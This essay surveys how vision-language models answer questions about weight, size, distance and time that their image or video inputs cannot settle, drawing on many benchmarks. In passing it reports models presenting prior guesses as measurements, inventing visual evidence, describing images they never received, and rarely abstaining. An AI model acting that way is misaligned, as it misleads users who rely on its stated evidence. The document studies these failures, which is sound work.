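# When AI models cite evidence their inputs cannot contain

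## What an input can settle and what it cannot

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. They often make claims that their input could not have supported. Suppose someone photographs a closed, hard-shelled suitcase standing on a floor and asks a model how much it weighs. The suitcase looks the same full or empty, so the picture cannot show whether it weighs 4 kilograms or 20. If the model answers "14 kilograms", it did not get that number from the picture.

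In statistics, a fact is *identifiable* from an input if no two situations that differ in that fact would produce the same input. The suitcase's colour is identifiable from a decent photograph because a red case and a green one give different pictures. Its weight is not identifiable, because a light case and a heavy one can produce the same file, pixel for pixel. However good a model is, if it commits to a single weight from that file, it must be wrong about at least one of the two cases.

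The definition depends on which situations count as possible. A green suitcase might look red in a photograph taken under strange lighting, and if every conceivable trick counts, hardly anything is identifiable. In practice, people consider only situations that might really occur, which include both full and empty suitcases. The rest of the picture also matters. An airline tag with the weight printed on it would settle the question, and a porter straining to lift the suitcase would be a strong hint.

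Robotics researchers face this problem because a robot has to choose how hard to grip an object before touching it. For *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) filmed about 300 everyday objects from all sides with a phone that also measured depth, then asked vision-language models for the objects' masses. They call the task "fundamentally underconstrained" even with depth, because depth does not reveal density. Shown a pair of kitchen tongs, one model assumed a standard length, calculated a volume of roughly 100 cubic centimetres, multiplied it by a typical density for nylon and silicone, and got 0.12 kilograms.

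Estimating an object's mass from typical values works better than one might expect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.778 without any aids, where the score is the smaller of the true and estimated masses divided by the larger, and 1 is perfect. Typical values work well for typical objects but much less well for a suitcase, whose contents can weigh several times as much as the shell. Some researchers narrow the question. *Visual Affordance Prediction* (2025), for example, compares methods that estimate a container's mass regardless of its contents.

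### How a vision-language model arrives at an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these models into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. In the common design, the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of the rest of the image. A projector, which can be as simple as one matrix multiplication, converts those lists into the format the language model uses for pieces of text. The converted lists, called image tokens, go into the prompt alongside the question. The language model then writes its answer one piece at a time, computing the probability of every possible next piece at each step.

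*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, processes each image at 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder divides the image into 4,096 patches, and an averaging step reduces these to 256 tokens, so each token represents a block of 56 by 56 pixels. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that developers train such models to predict only the text, not the image tokens.

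The language model usually brings a great deal of knowledge from its earlier training on text, including, presumably, what suitcases tend to weigh. What a model expects before it looks at the input is its *prior*. Probability theory describes how a prior ought to combine with evidence. Take the odds that the suitcase is full rather than empty, as they stood before anyone looked. Multiply them by a ratio: how probable this picture is if the case is full, divided by how probable it is if the case is empty. The result is the odds after looking. For the closed suitcase the ratio is exactly 1, and the odds come out as they went in. The photograph has told the model that the object is a suitcase, and of what size, but on the matter of full or empty the answer is all prior. (A language model need not carry out this multiplication. It is a yardstick for what a sound answer would look like.)

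Many facts fall between the suitcase's colour and its weight in how well an input can settle them. Bare trees in a photograph make winter much more likely than summer, so the ratio is large, but it is finite because trees are also bare in early spring, after a fire, or when they are dead. Strictly speaking, the season is not identifiable from bare trees, yet "probably winter" is a good inference, and a model that refused to make it would be unhelpful. "Not identifiable" therefore covers both facts for which the input gives no evidence and facts for which it gives good but incomplete evidence, and a model should answer differently in the two cases.

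A model's prior can also conflict with the evidence in its input. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 recoloured pictures of familiar things, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour the object is in the picture or what colour it usually is. In the examples the study analyses, the model answers both questions correctly, so it can separate what it sees from what it expects, at least when the question makes clear which one to report. With an ordinary red strawberry, the prior and the image give the same answer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) points out that a model relying on its prior may then score as well as one that uses the image.

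### Where the evidence went missing

Sometimes the sensor never recorded the fact. A camera does not record weight or what is behind a door. A single photograph generally does not establish an object's size either, since a small near object and a large far one can produce the same picture (*scale ambiguity*). Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, give a household example in which a robot that can only look is asked what is inside a box in the living room.

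In other cases the sensor recorded the fact, but later processing discarded it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Claude models take in an image as blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. Images above a size limit are shrunk first, and only the first frame of an animation is used. Small print that is legible on the user's screen may therefore be illegible in the version the model receives. Even more is lost from video. Yokomizo and colleagues recorded 15 seconds at 30 frames a second and passed on about 15 of the 450 frames. If frames arrive without their times, the speed of anything in them is lost too. A CT file records how many millimetres separate neighbouring pixels, but a slice saved as an ordinary picture usually does not.

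Whether an input can settle a question should be judged from what reaches the model after shrinking and sampling, not from the original file. The gap between the two is the easiest to miss because the person asking can often see the answer in the original.

Sometimes the input never arrives, as when a user asks about a scan but forgets to attach it, or the upload fails. Wu and colleagues describe a robot that was asked whether the bathroom floor was wet and answered that it was dry, although the robot had not been to the bathroom.

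The remedy depends on the kind of gap. Finding the suitcase's weight requires a scale, reading the small print requires a crop at full resolution, and the missing scan only needs to be attached.

### Guesses, invented perceptions and misreadings

When an input cannot settle a question, one mistake a model can make is to present a guess from its prior as a measurement. Given a photograph of a suitcase, for example, it might write "The suitcase weighs 14 kilograms." The guess may be sensible, and even right, but the wording lets the reader believe that the figure came from the photograph.

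A model can also cite something it did not perceive. Suppose it says a suitcase weighs 14 kilograms and adds that the bulging sides show the case is tightly packed, when the sides are rigid and flat. The added sentence is false even if the weight is right. I think it also does more harm to anyone who relies on it, because a careful reader asks what evidence supports a claim, and here the evidence is made up.

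*PhysQuantAgent* shows the same fault in pictures. One of its aids uses an image generator to draw the inside of an object, and the drawings sometimes contained things that did not exist, which raised the mass estimates. The extreme case is a *mirage*, in which a model describes a picture it never received. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that such descriptions did not differ in style from descriptions of real pictures. OpenAI calls an unsupported claim about a person an *ungrounded inference*.

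In ordinary hallucination, by contrast, the input could settle the question, but the model misreads it. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on counting a feature of a familiar subject, in normal pictures and in pictures with the number altered. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the errors gave the usual number. People stayed close to perfect. The models again favoured their prior expectations, but here the right answer was visible, and redirecting their attention to the relevant part of the picture moved their answers towards it. That fix cannot work for the suitcase, because the input does not contain the answer.

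Published definitions often don't separate claims the input can settle from claims it cannot. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) counts as hallucination anything the image contradicts or fails to support. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, comes closer by separating visible events that are misreported from claims with no visual support. But its second group includes a model's report that a watermelon breaks, which the video can settle because it shows the watermelon intact.

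### What a good answer contains

A good answer about the suitcase would say that the photograph does not show its weight, then estimate a range, perhaps 3 to 5 kilograms if the case is empty and up to about 23 if someone has packed it for a flight. It would explain that the estimate is for an ordinary case holding ordinary luggage, and mention that a luggage scale would give the actual weight.

*Abstention*, saying only that the input does not settle the question, is honest but often unhelpful. The robot still has to grip the object. It can start from a rough estimate and correct it using readings from its force sensors, provided that no earlier part of the system has presented the estimate as a measurement.

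Researchers do not agree on how to score hedged answers. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations, because they consider such expressions desirable. That rule lets through "it looks like 14 kilograms", which is hedged but gives no basis for the figure. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of physics questions about videos, sorts replies into answers and abstentions, and counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer. It has no separate category for a properly labelled estimate.

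### Early work on unanswerable questions

Early test sets for visual question answering were mostly built on the assumption that the image contained the answer. That assumption did not hold for many questions from blind people, who could not check whether their photographs showed what they were asking about. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, published 31,173 questions from blind users of a phone app, who had photographed something and asked about it aloud. They asked, for example, when food expired or what temperature the oven was set to. Ten crowd workers answered each question, and could reply "unsuitable image" if the photograph was bad or "unanswerable" if the content was not there. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the replies were one or the other.

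Three existing systems, trained on a standard set, scored between 6% and 7% on the unanswerable questions. Versions trained on the new data scored about 80%. Much of that gain may come from spotting bad photographs, since the image alone predicted answerability fairly well. Spotting a bad photograph is easier than recognising that a clear photograph of a suitcase doesn't show how much it weighs.

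Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, sorted the reasons into 13 categories, most of them illustrated with a photograph of a picnic. Seven concern missing or uncertain information:

- details too fine to make out, such as the colour of a man's eyes
- things hidden behind other things
- things outside the frame
- spatial relations the picture leaves open, such as which of two women is taller
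- facts that a viewer with the right general knowledge could probably work out, such as the decade
- facts that some photographs show and this one does not, such as what people ate for lunch
- facts that hardly any photograph could show, such as whether a woman has perfect pitch

The other six are false premises ("What color is the horse?"), bad images, irrelevant questions, remarks that are not questions, nonsense and gibberish. Davis proposed that the model should deny a false premise, and that for the seven above it should say that it is impossible to tell or, if someone else might be able to, that it cannot judge. Working out what is missing, and why, is the first step towards getting it. A robot at the picnic, for example, could move its camera, wait for people to stand up, or ask.

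Davis repeats an example he attributes to the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Someone is asked whether the President is sitting or standing at this moment, says he has no idea, and is told to think harder. He knows that thinking harder will not help, though it is not easy to explain how he knows.

Later test sets measure how often models abstain when they should. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models from 2025 or earlier, abstained on 42.79% of the questions that called for it, compared with 91.17% for people. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) used unedited photographs and gave the models no hint that a question might be unanswerable. On average, eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and three closed models on 16.3%. When asked directly whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, the open models rejected 78.0%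 of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. But the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the questions that the image did answer.

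## Size and distance from a single photograph

Size is the clearest example of a fact that a photograph leaves open, because a short formula shows exactly what is missing. The simplest model of a camera is a dark box with a pinhole in the front. Light from an object passes through the hole and forms an image on the back wall, and similar triangles give the height of that image:

h = fH/Z

Here H is the object's real height, Z is its distance from the pinhole, and f is the focal length, the distance from the pinhole to the back wall. If f is in pixels, so is h. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels. A mug 10 cm tall and 50 cm from the camera spans 1,000 × 10 / 50 = 200 pixels. A mug 20 cm tall and 100 cm away spans 1,000 × 20 / 100, also 200 pixels.

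The formula does fix the ratio H/Z, which equals h/f. Here it is 0.2, so the mug's height is one fifth of its distance from the camera. Anyone who knows either the height or the distance can work out the other. Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOP-Refer* that if the focal length is also unknown, even the ratio can't be determined.

A 20 cm mug would look odd next to an ordinary teaspoon, but the image alone can't establish that the teaspoon is ordinary, because the same argument applies to the whole scene. If every length in the room doubles, including the distance to the camera, H and Z double together for every point and no pixel moves. A perfect doll's house photographed from close up gives the same picture as a real house. Relative sizes within a scene may therefore be identifiable, but the scene's overall size is not. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Single View Metrology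 in the Wild*, call this ambiguity "inherent to the projective nature of image formation".

### What fixes the scale

A bank card is 8.56 cm wide. If one stands next to the 10 cm mug, facing the camera and also 50 cm away, it spans 171 pixels. Since 171 pixels correspond to 8.56 cm at that distance, the mug's 200 pixels correspond to 10 cm. This calculation doesn't require the focal length or the distance.

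The method requires the card and the mug to be equally far from the camera. If the card is 5 cm further back, it spans only 156 pixels, and the same calculation makes the mug 11 cm tall. The estimate is too large by the ratio of the two distances, 55/50, or 10%. From 2 metres away, the same 5 cm gap would cause an error of only 2.5%, so stepping back before taking the picture helps. A card turned 25 degrees away from facing the camera looks about 10% narrower, which also makes the mug come out at about 11 cm.

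The camera's height above the ground can replace the card. Zhu and colleagues give a simple version of the formula, which holds when the camera is roughly level and the object stands on flat ground. Suppose the camera is 150 cm up, and a suitcase in the picture has its base 300 pixels below the horizon and its top 180 pixels below. The suitcase spans 120 of those 300 pixels, so it is 120/300 of the camera's height, or 60 cm. Its distance cancels out because moving the suitcase further away would shrink both pixel measurements by the same factor.

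In short, these supply the missing length:

- a reference object of known size, at the same distance as the thing to be measured
- a known camera height, with flat ground and a horizon that someone can locate
- a stereo pair of cameras a known distance apart, since near objects shift more between the two views than far ones
- a depth sensor, which measures Z directly

Other information only narrows the range. The focal length fixes just the ratio of size to distance, and some models cannot use even that. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) tested small Qwen3.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on distances in metres. The largest scored 0.46, where 1 is perfect, and 0.17 when the prompt also gave the camera's parameters as text. Without any images, it scored 0.29.

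Recognising the object narrows the range too. Most mugs are between 8 and 12 cm tall, so an assumed height of 10 cm may be wrong by 20%. Every length calculated from that height is then wrong by the same proportion and in the same direction. A mug estimated to be 50 cm away could be anywhere from 40 to 60 cm away, and a table that looks 15 mugs long, estimated at 150 cm, could be 120 or 180 cm. These estimates are consistent with one another, so comparing them will not expose the mistake. The error is larger for volume. The true volume could be about half the estimate or 1.7 times as large, which matters if a robot uses volume to estimate weight.

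Some familiar objects indicate scale more reliably than others because their sizes vary less. Zhu and colleagues assumed that people average 1.70 metres tall, with a standard deviation of 0.09 metres (about 5%), and that cars average 1.59 metres tall, with a standard deviation of 0.21 metres (about 13%).

### Teaching models to answer in metres

Developers still wanted models to give actual measurements, because a robot needs more than ratios to reach for a cup. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built SpatialVLM, a vision-language model trained to state distances and differences in size. They trained it on a very large set of questions and answers about 3D scenes, which they collected from internet images.

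The same year, Liao and colleagues published Q-Spatial Bench, which tests models on size and distance questions about single images, along with a prompt that encourages models to look for a reference object and reason from it. The prompt made the estimates more accurate, but it does not give the reference object's size, so the scale remains ambiguous, as Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Metric-Bench*. A model that reasons from a door in the background, for example, still has to supply the usual height of a door from memory.

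Specialised systems for metric depth estimation, which assign a distance in metres to every pixel, face the same problem. Many networks are good at relative depth, meaning which parts of a scene are nearer and by what proportion. Converting relative depth to metres requires a scale and usually an offset. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration*, assume that a single view does not reveal the scale. Their system predicts a range of plausible scales and offsets from a caption that a model writes for the image, since a caption mentioning a toy car suggests a smaller scene than one mentioning a car. It then uses image features to choose a value within the range.

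On indoor photographs, their method with one small depth network gave distances that were wrong by 14.4% on average, slightly better than the 14.7% of an earlier method that used the caption alone. When they instead fitted the scale and offset of each image to the true distances, the average error fell to 5.8%. The network estimated the room's shape fairly well, and most of the error came from converting that shape to metres.

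### Where the centimetres come from

If a photograph does not determine the scale, a model that answers in centimetres must get the number from another source or a mixture of sources. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which. Their test, Metric VQA, has 10,813 questions of the form "How tall is this microwave?" Of these, 10,482 cover nine kinds of everyday object, such as chairs, cups and shoes, in frames from an existing video collection. The other 331 cover about 99 different objects in 70 photographs of cluttered everyday places, such as kitchens and desks. The team measured those objects with a tape, and they range from 0.8 to 245 cm.

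The team tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 397 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true size. On the cluttered photographs, the two best models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, each got 30.8% right. ChatGPT 5.5, given only the questions and not the photographs, got 36.9%. One person who estimated every size from the photographs got 39.3%.

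ChatGPT 5.5 is a different and stronger model, so its lead without images does not mean that images are useless. Given the questions alone, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 20.8% and Qwen3.5-397B scored 24.8%, and the photographs added 10 and 6 points, respectively. On the nine familiar kinds of object, these two models scored 38.9% and 43.6% with images, while ChatGPT 5.5 scored 32.4% without them. The person got only eight more questions right than ChatGPT 5.5, but had an average error of 6.5 cm, compared with 9.5 cm for ChatGPT 5.5. Looking at the scene apparently helped the person avoid large mistakes more than it helped them get within 10%.

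Still, a model that has never seen a particular microwave can estimate its size almost as well as a person who has, because it knows about microwaves in general. To see what the image adds, Meivar and colleagues separated six kinds of evidence: what the question alone suggests, the object's pixels, what the object is, its immediate surroundings, how large it looks, and the geometry of the scene. They then altered the cluttered photographs to remove or change one kind at a time, keeping the question the same.

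| Change to the input | Evidence it tests | Result in the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | What the question alone suggests | The best open model scores 24.8% |
| Grey out all but the object, and compare with a random patch of equal area | The object's own pixels | The object beats the patch in 6 models, by up to 15.7 points |
| Show only a different object from the same photograph | What the object is | Accuracy falls in 8 models, by up to 20.3 points |
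| Show the object with a 50-pixel margin around it | Immediate surroundings | Accuracy rises in 5 models, by up to 6.7 points |
| Enlarge the object 1.4 times, or shrink it to 0.6 | How large it looks | Enlarging leaves the typical answer unchanged in all 12, and shrinking lowers it in 2 |
| Bend the image as a distorting lens would | Geometry of the scene | Accuracy falls under both kinds of bending in 1 model |

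The wrong-object test had the most consistent effect. Models did much worse when asked about a microwave but shown only a cup, so most of them use the picture rather than answering from the question's wording alone. They use it mainly to identify the object.

In the zoom test, the object is 2.33 times as wide in pixels in the larger version as in the smaller one. A model that measured the object in pixels and multiplied by a fixed scale to get centimetres would change its answer by the same factor. None of the models did. Ignoring the zoom is correct, because enlarging a photograph of a microwave does not change the microwave's real size, but it also shows that the models do not use this method.

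The lens test is weaker evidence. Bending the image disturbs the converging lines that a careful viewer would use to compare objects at different distances, so a model that relied on those lines should do worse. But real photographs are often slightly bent too, and a model could have learned to tolerate it. Stronger evidence comes from greying out everything except the object, which removes every door, plate and chair that could have set the scale. Several models did just as well this way. Qwen3-VL-235B got 33.0% right, compared with 30.7% with the full scene, though Qwen3.5-397B fell from 30.4% to 23.7%.

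The team also trained three of the smaller models on the questions about the nine familiar kinds of object. They used LoRA, a method that uses little compute because it trains small sets of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested the models on the cluttered photographs, which they had kept out of the training. All three improved, by 11.6, 9.9 and 2.1 points. But when the team repeated the altered-image tests, they found no new use of perspective or apparent size. The models had become better at recognising objects, using the immediate surroundings, or recalling typical sizes.

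Meivar and colleagues conclude that a model's "centimeter estimate should not be treated as a measurement". The models' answers did not include this warning. Seven of the 12 models gave a number for all 331 questions, and the other five failed to do so at most 1.8% of the time. The two best models gave estimates more than twice the true size on about 7% of the questions, and the worst model did so on nearly 24%.

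The prompt explains part of this, because it asked for a single number in centimetres. A model that followed the instruction could not give a range or say that it was guessing. The result shows that these models comply when someone demands a number, but it shows little about how they would answer a more open question.

### What a reference object changes

In the mug example, a bank card at the right distance removed the ambiguity. Real photographs are messier, and it is not obvious that models use the references in them.

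Alker, Schedl and Stöckl (2025), in *Detection and Measurement of Hailstones with Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected 474 photographs of hailstones, 2 to 11 cm across, that people in Austria had posted after storms. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all now well behind the best models. One prompt asked for the largest diameter. The other had the model first name a reference object in the picture, such as a hand or a coin, and then estimate the diameter using that object's typical dimensions.

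GPT-4o with the two-stage prompt did best, with an average error of 0.75 cm when the picture showed a hand, 1.32 cm with a ruler and 1.73 cm with no clear reference. As expected from geometry, the error was largest without a reference, but the groups contain different photographs. Someone holding a hailstone usually photographs it from close up, while many pictures without a reference show a lawn from a distance, so the difference in error can't all be attributed to the hand.

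The ruler's poor result seems odd, since it is the only one of these objects marked in centimetres. Alker and colleagues suspect that many of the rulers were tilted, which would have the same effect as turning the bank card. Also, a hailstone lying in someone's palm is almost exactly as far from the camera as the palm is.

GPT-4o's estimates correlated fairly well with the true diameters (0.71) but were 0.72 cm too low on average. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, was 1.47 cm. Answering 4.2 cm, the average diameter, for every photograph would have given an error of 1.46 cm. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because it was not given the average and its error includes 14 photographs for which it gave no number and the team entered zero. Still, the comparison suggests that the model was much better at telling large hailstones from small ones than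 at estimating their actual size.

Those zeros also complicate the comparison of the two prompts. Asked directly, GPT-4o gave no usable number for 160 of the 474 photographs, and GPT-4o-mini gave none for 111. Most of these photographs showed distant hail, where declining to answer is reasonable, although a limit on answer length may have cut some replies short. The study scored each missing number as an estimate of zero, which is a larger error than almost any guess would have produced. With the two-stage prompt, both models nearly always gave a number, and the average error fell from 2.04 to 1.12 cm for GPT-4o and from 1.65 to 1.20 cm for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had rarely or never failed to give a number when asked directly, and both did slightly worse with two stages. Much of the gain therefore came from models giving a number more often, and the study offers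 little evidence that naming a reference object improves the estimates themselves.

Xi and colleagues removed one source of doubt by stating the sizes of the reference objects in the question. A typical question in Metric-Bench gives the length of one object in a photograph of a room, the height of another and the width of a third, and asks for the length of a fourth. There are 1,340 such questions, scored by how many of ten tolerances an answer meets, from within 50% of the truth to within 5%. A perfect score is 100. On a sample of 400 questions, people scored 76.8, GPT-5-mini 37.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34.0. The best general open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 39.2 on the full set. These models had enough information to set the scale, at least roughly, but used it much less effectively than people did.

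The open models whose reasoning the team examined typically found the reference object, counted pixels and scaled up or down, as in the bank card calculation. This worked when the two objects were close together but failed when they were far apart, because the models did not correct for distance.

Xi and colleagues then trained their own model, MetricReasoner, rewarding answers close to the true value. It scored 48.6. For this model alone, they also varied the number of measurements in the question. It scored 47.6 with none, 48.3 with two, 48.6 with four and 46.9 with five. They conclude that a moderate number is best, but the model did almost as well with none, so it cannot be getting much from the measurements. It seems more likely that MetricReasoner learned how large things tend to be in rooms like those in its training data, which would match what Meivar and colleagues found after training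 their three models.

The Metric-Bench prompt asks the model to state its assumptions and "uncertainty bounds" as it reasons. The rewards depend only on the format and the final number, not on how well MetricReasoner states those assumptions and bounds.

### Are familiar sizes good enough evidence?

One might object that this is too strict. People know roughly how tall mugs and doors are, and when they use that knowledge to interpret a photograph, they are rarely far wrong. A model that does the same is making a sensible inference, like inferring winter from bare trees.

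This is largely right, as long as the model gives a range and states its assumptions, as it should for the suitcase's weight. Keeping the range also allows a better estimate, because the model can compare estimates based on several objects of roughly known size in the same scene and use them to correct each other.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniMetric*, turned this into a method for video. Their software builds a 3D model of the scene in arbitrary units. ByteDance's vision-language model Seed1.8 then picks out familiar objects and gives a range of plausible heights for each. Dividing each range by the object's height in the 3D model gives a range for the scale of the whole scene.

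Suppose the mug is 2 units tall in the 3D model and a door is 40 units tall. If the mug is 8 to 12 cm tall, one unit is 4 to 6 cm. If the door is 196 to 210 cm tall, one unit is 4.9 to 5.25 cm. Only values from 4.9 to 5.25 cm satisfy both, so the mug must be between 9.8 and 10.5 cm tall. This narrows the mug's range from 4 cm to less than 1 cm without any measurement. When the ranges do not overlap, the method uses the scale that violates them least, giving more weight to objects whose ranges are more reliable.

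Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 193 video sequences, supplying the objects' exact relative heights so that the only errors came from the model's size estimates. With a single observation, the average scale error was 4.5% to 7.2%, depending on the dataset. With up to 50 observations, counting repeated views of the same object, the error fell to between 1.1% and 2.2%. In a separate experiment with real 3D reconstructions, the results got worse when they replaced each range with its midpoint.

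Yang and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of an average of N estimates falls in proportion to 1/N, provided the errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated. But in a nursery school, where every chair, table and sink is small, the errors are all in the same direction, so adding more chairs does not help. A doll's house is the extreme case, because all its furniture is consistent with the same wrong scale.

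Real reconstructions also introduce their own errors. Across nine reconstruction models, the method cut the average depth error by 54%, but the remaining error was still 34% in driving scenes and 38% in scenes filmed mostly by robots. The method works with ranges throughout but ends by choosing a single scale. It could report how wide the remaining range was, which someone relying on the result would want to know.

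The width of the range should depend on what the picture shows. The range can be narrow if a photograph of a mug also shows a door, a person and a sheet of printer paper, but only a very wide range is justified for an unfamiliar machine part on a plain background. If a model answers only "14.5 cm", the reader can't tell whether the photograph justifies a narrow range or a wide one.

### The strongest closed models of late 2026

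In Metric VQA, only open models received images, and the closed models in the hailstone study and Metric-Bench were small or old. Hodan and colleagues tested newer closed models in November 2026. In their benchmark, BOP-Refer, a model receives a photograph, the camera's focal length and a description such as "the biggest mug", and must return a 3D box around the object, with its size and position in real units. The 17 models included Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

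These three almost always found the right object and typically placed it within 0.6 degrees of the correct direction from the camera. Their median errors were 7% to 18% in distance and 7% to 15% in size. The typical object in the test was about 8 cm across and 78 cm away, so these distance errors would put it 5 to 14 cm too near or too far, and a robot's gripper would often miss it.

To find where the errors came from, Hodan and colleagues gave the models part of the answer. The object's exact position in the picture hardly helped, but scores rose sharply when the models were told its distance in metres. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how well the corners of the box match, Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 60.3 to 87.5, Claude Opus 5.5 from 46.5 to 87.5, and GPT-6 Astra from 39.4 to 90.6. When the focal length is known, distance is the only other number that has to be supplied to h = fH/Z.

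Newer models are better at this, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 18.4 on the same test. Better guesses about typical sizes could explain much of the progress, and Hodan and colleagues recommend stronger knowledge of object sizes as one way to improve further. In one of the nine sets of photographs, however, the camera is always at nearly the same distance from the objects. Gemini 4 Carbon's median error there was 2%, while Claude Opus 5.5's was 21%. Hodan and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have learned the distance from public copies of the data. If so, its accuracy would not carry over to photographs taken elsewhere.

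Judging which of two things is larger or nearer is easier than giving a length in metres. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) reports scores above 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B on relative distance, and a sharp drop when the same kind of question required a number. But even comparisons can go wrong when the picture is misleading. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) rendered scenes of coloured blocks with random sizes, so knowledge of familiar objects couldn't help. In one scene, a cube spans 132 pixels and the gap between two other objects spans 60, but the cube would easily fit through the gap. It looks larger only because it is much closer to the camera. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all said it would not fit.

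Across five kinds of comparison, the three models were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the flat picture suggested the right answer than when it suggested the wrong one. Part of this gap arose because the misleading scenes in two of the comparisons were also harder in other ways. Excluding those two, the gap was 7 to 29 points. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, and for two of them, more reasoning narrowed the gap on the fitting question but did not close it. The models could do the geometry when they were given the numbers. With the objects' coordinates on the ground and a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% correctly.

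In Metric VQA, the size of an object in the picture hardly affected the answers, but the task was different. A model asked for the height of a microwave can recall how tall microwaves are. Anonymous blocks have no known size to recall, and the models relied on how large the blocks looked.

Neither BOP-Refer nor CueClash lets models answer that the picture does not show enough to tell, so they cannot show whether the newest models would do so. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave that option to eight slightly older models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. They rendered furnished rooms and moved a second object in front of the one they were asking about, until less than 5% of the first object was visible. "Cannot determine" was then the right answer to questions that depended on seeing the hidden object, such as how its size compared with another's. The models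 chose that answer only slightly more often as the object disappeared, and not consistently.

In other scenes, both objects were in full view but the camera was much closer to one. As the distortion grew, the models increasingly judged by size in the picture. The stronger models could often pick the most informative of five camera positions when asked to, but did much worse when they first had to detect that the current view was poor. Prompts that made the models reason in set steps helped with the unanswerable questions but lowered accuracy on the answerable ones.

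## Time, motion and sound

A photograph leaves out time as well as scale. A ball in mid-air looks the same going up as coming down, so a still does not show which way the ball is moving or how fast. It also does not show how long anything lasted or which of two events came first.

Some still images contain clues about motion and time. A moving ball leaves a streak while the shutter is open. If the streak is 20 pixels longer than the ball and the shutter was open for a fiftieth of a second, the ball was crossing the picture at 1,000 pixels per second. But the streak looks the same whether the ball was moving left or right. Calculating the speed also requires the exposure time, which is usually in the file's metadata and may not reach the model. A clock on the wall shows the hour, if it is right, but not whether it is morning or evening. The length of a shadow shows how high the sun is, but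 not whether it is before or after noon, because the sun reaches the same height once on each side of noon.

### Dating a photograph

In *What Time Tells Us?*, Lin, Hu and Jiao (2025) measured how well a model can tell the hour from a photograph. They collected 130,906 photographs with reliable times, mostly from social media, and trained a specialised model to match each one to an hour of the day. On photographs it had not been trained on, the model chose the right hour 20.6% of the time and was off by 172 minutes on average. Random guesses would be right about 4% of the time and off by six hours on average. Always guessing early afternoon would do better than random guessing, because people take most of their photographs during the day.

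All the models they compared tended to confuse hours on opposite sides of noon, as one would expect from the shadow example. Two older systems, retrained on the same photographs, almost never gave an hour between 1 and 5 a.m., because few of the training photographs came from those hours. If such a system is shown a dark street at 3 a.m., it gives an hour when people more often photograph dark streets.

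The light at a given hour also depends on the season, so 5 p.m. can be dark in December and bright in June. *GT-Loc* (2025) describes a system that predicts the month and hour together.

The year is often easier, because cars, clothes and signs change. Li, Chen and Wang (2026) gave 15 models 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years in *GTPred* and asked when and where each was taken. One shows a rally in San Francisco, where joke signs about a member of the Beatles date the picture to 1966. Models scored 1 for an exact year and less for larger errors, down to 0. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.88, GPT-5.1 scored 0.73, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 0.59. The photographs were already online with explanations of how to date them, so some models may have trained on them. Li, Chen and Wang doubt this, partly because GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4.1, whose training data ended before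 the explanations appeared.

The models also had to give their reasons, which GPT-5.1 graded against reference explanations. Qwen3-VL-32B's reasons scored 0.75, slightly above GPT-5.1's 0.74, although Qwen's dates were much less accurate. A good list of clues is therefore weak evidence that the year is right.

Simpler models can date pictures too. *A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) tested 37 models that represent pictures and phrases as points in the same space. Phrases that name years lie along a curve in chronological order, and the researchers date a picture by finding the nearest point on the curve. This method always produces a year, even for a photograph of a clear blue sky. In *Blind Dates* (2023), a model of this type dated 39,866 press photographs taken from 1950 to 1999 and tended to guess too early. The great majority were black and white, which may have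 made them look older.

Outside information can narrow the date of a photograph. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) uses the birth years of people in the picture. If someone born in 1950 looks about 30, the photograph dates from about 1980. It is hard to judge age precisely from a face, so the result is a range, but several people in one picture can narrow it.

### From frames to speed

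A model given a video may receive only a sample of its frames. At one frame a second, roughly the rate in *PhysQuantAgent*, a clap can fall between two frames. Sampling can also disguise motion. A ceiling fan that turns exactly twice a second looks stationary at that rate. If one marked blade appears a quarter-turn further around in the next frame, the fan may have made a quarter-turn, one and a quarter turns, or three quarters of a turn in the other direction.

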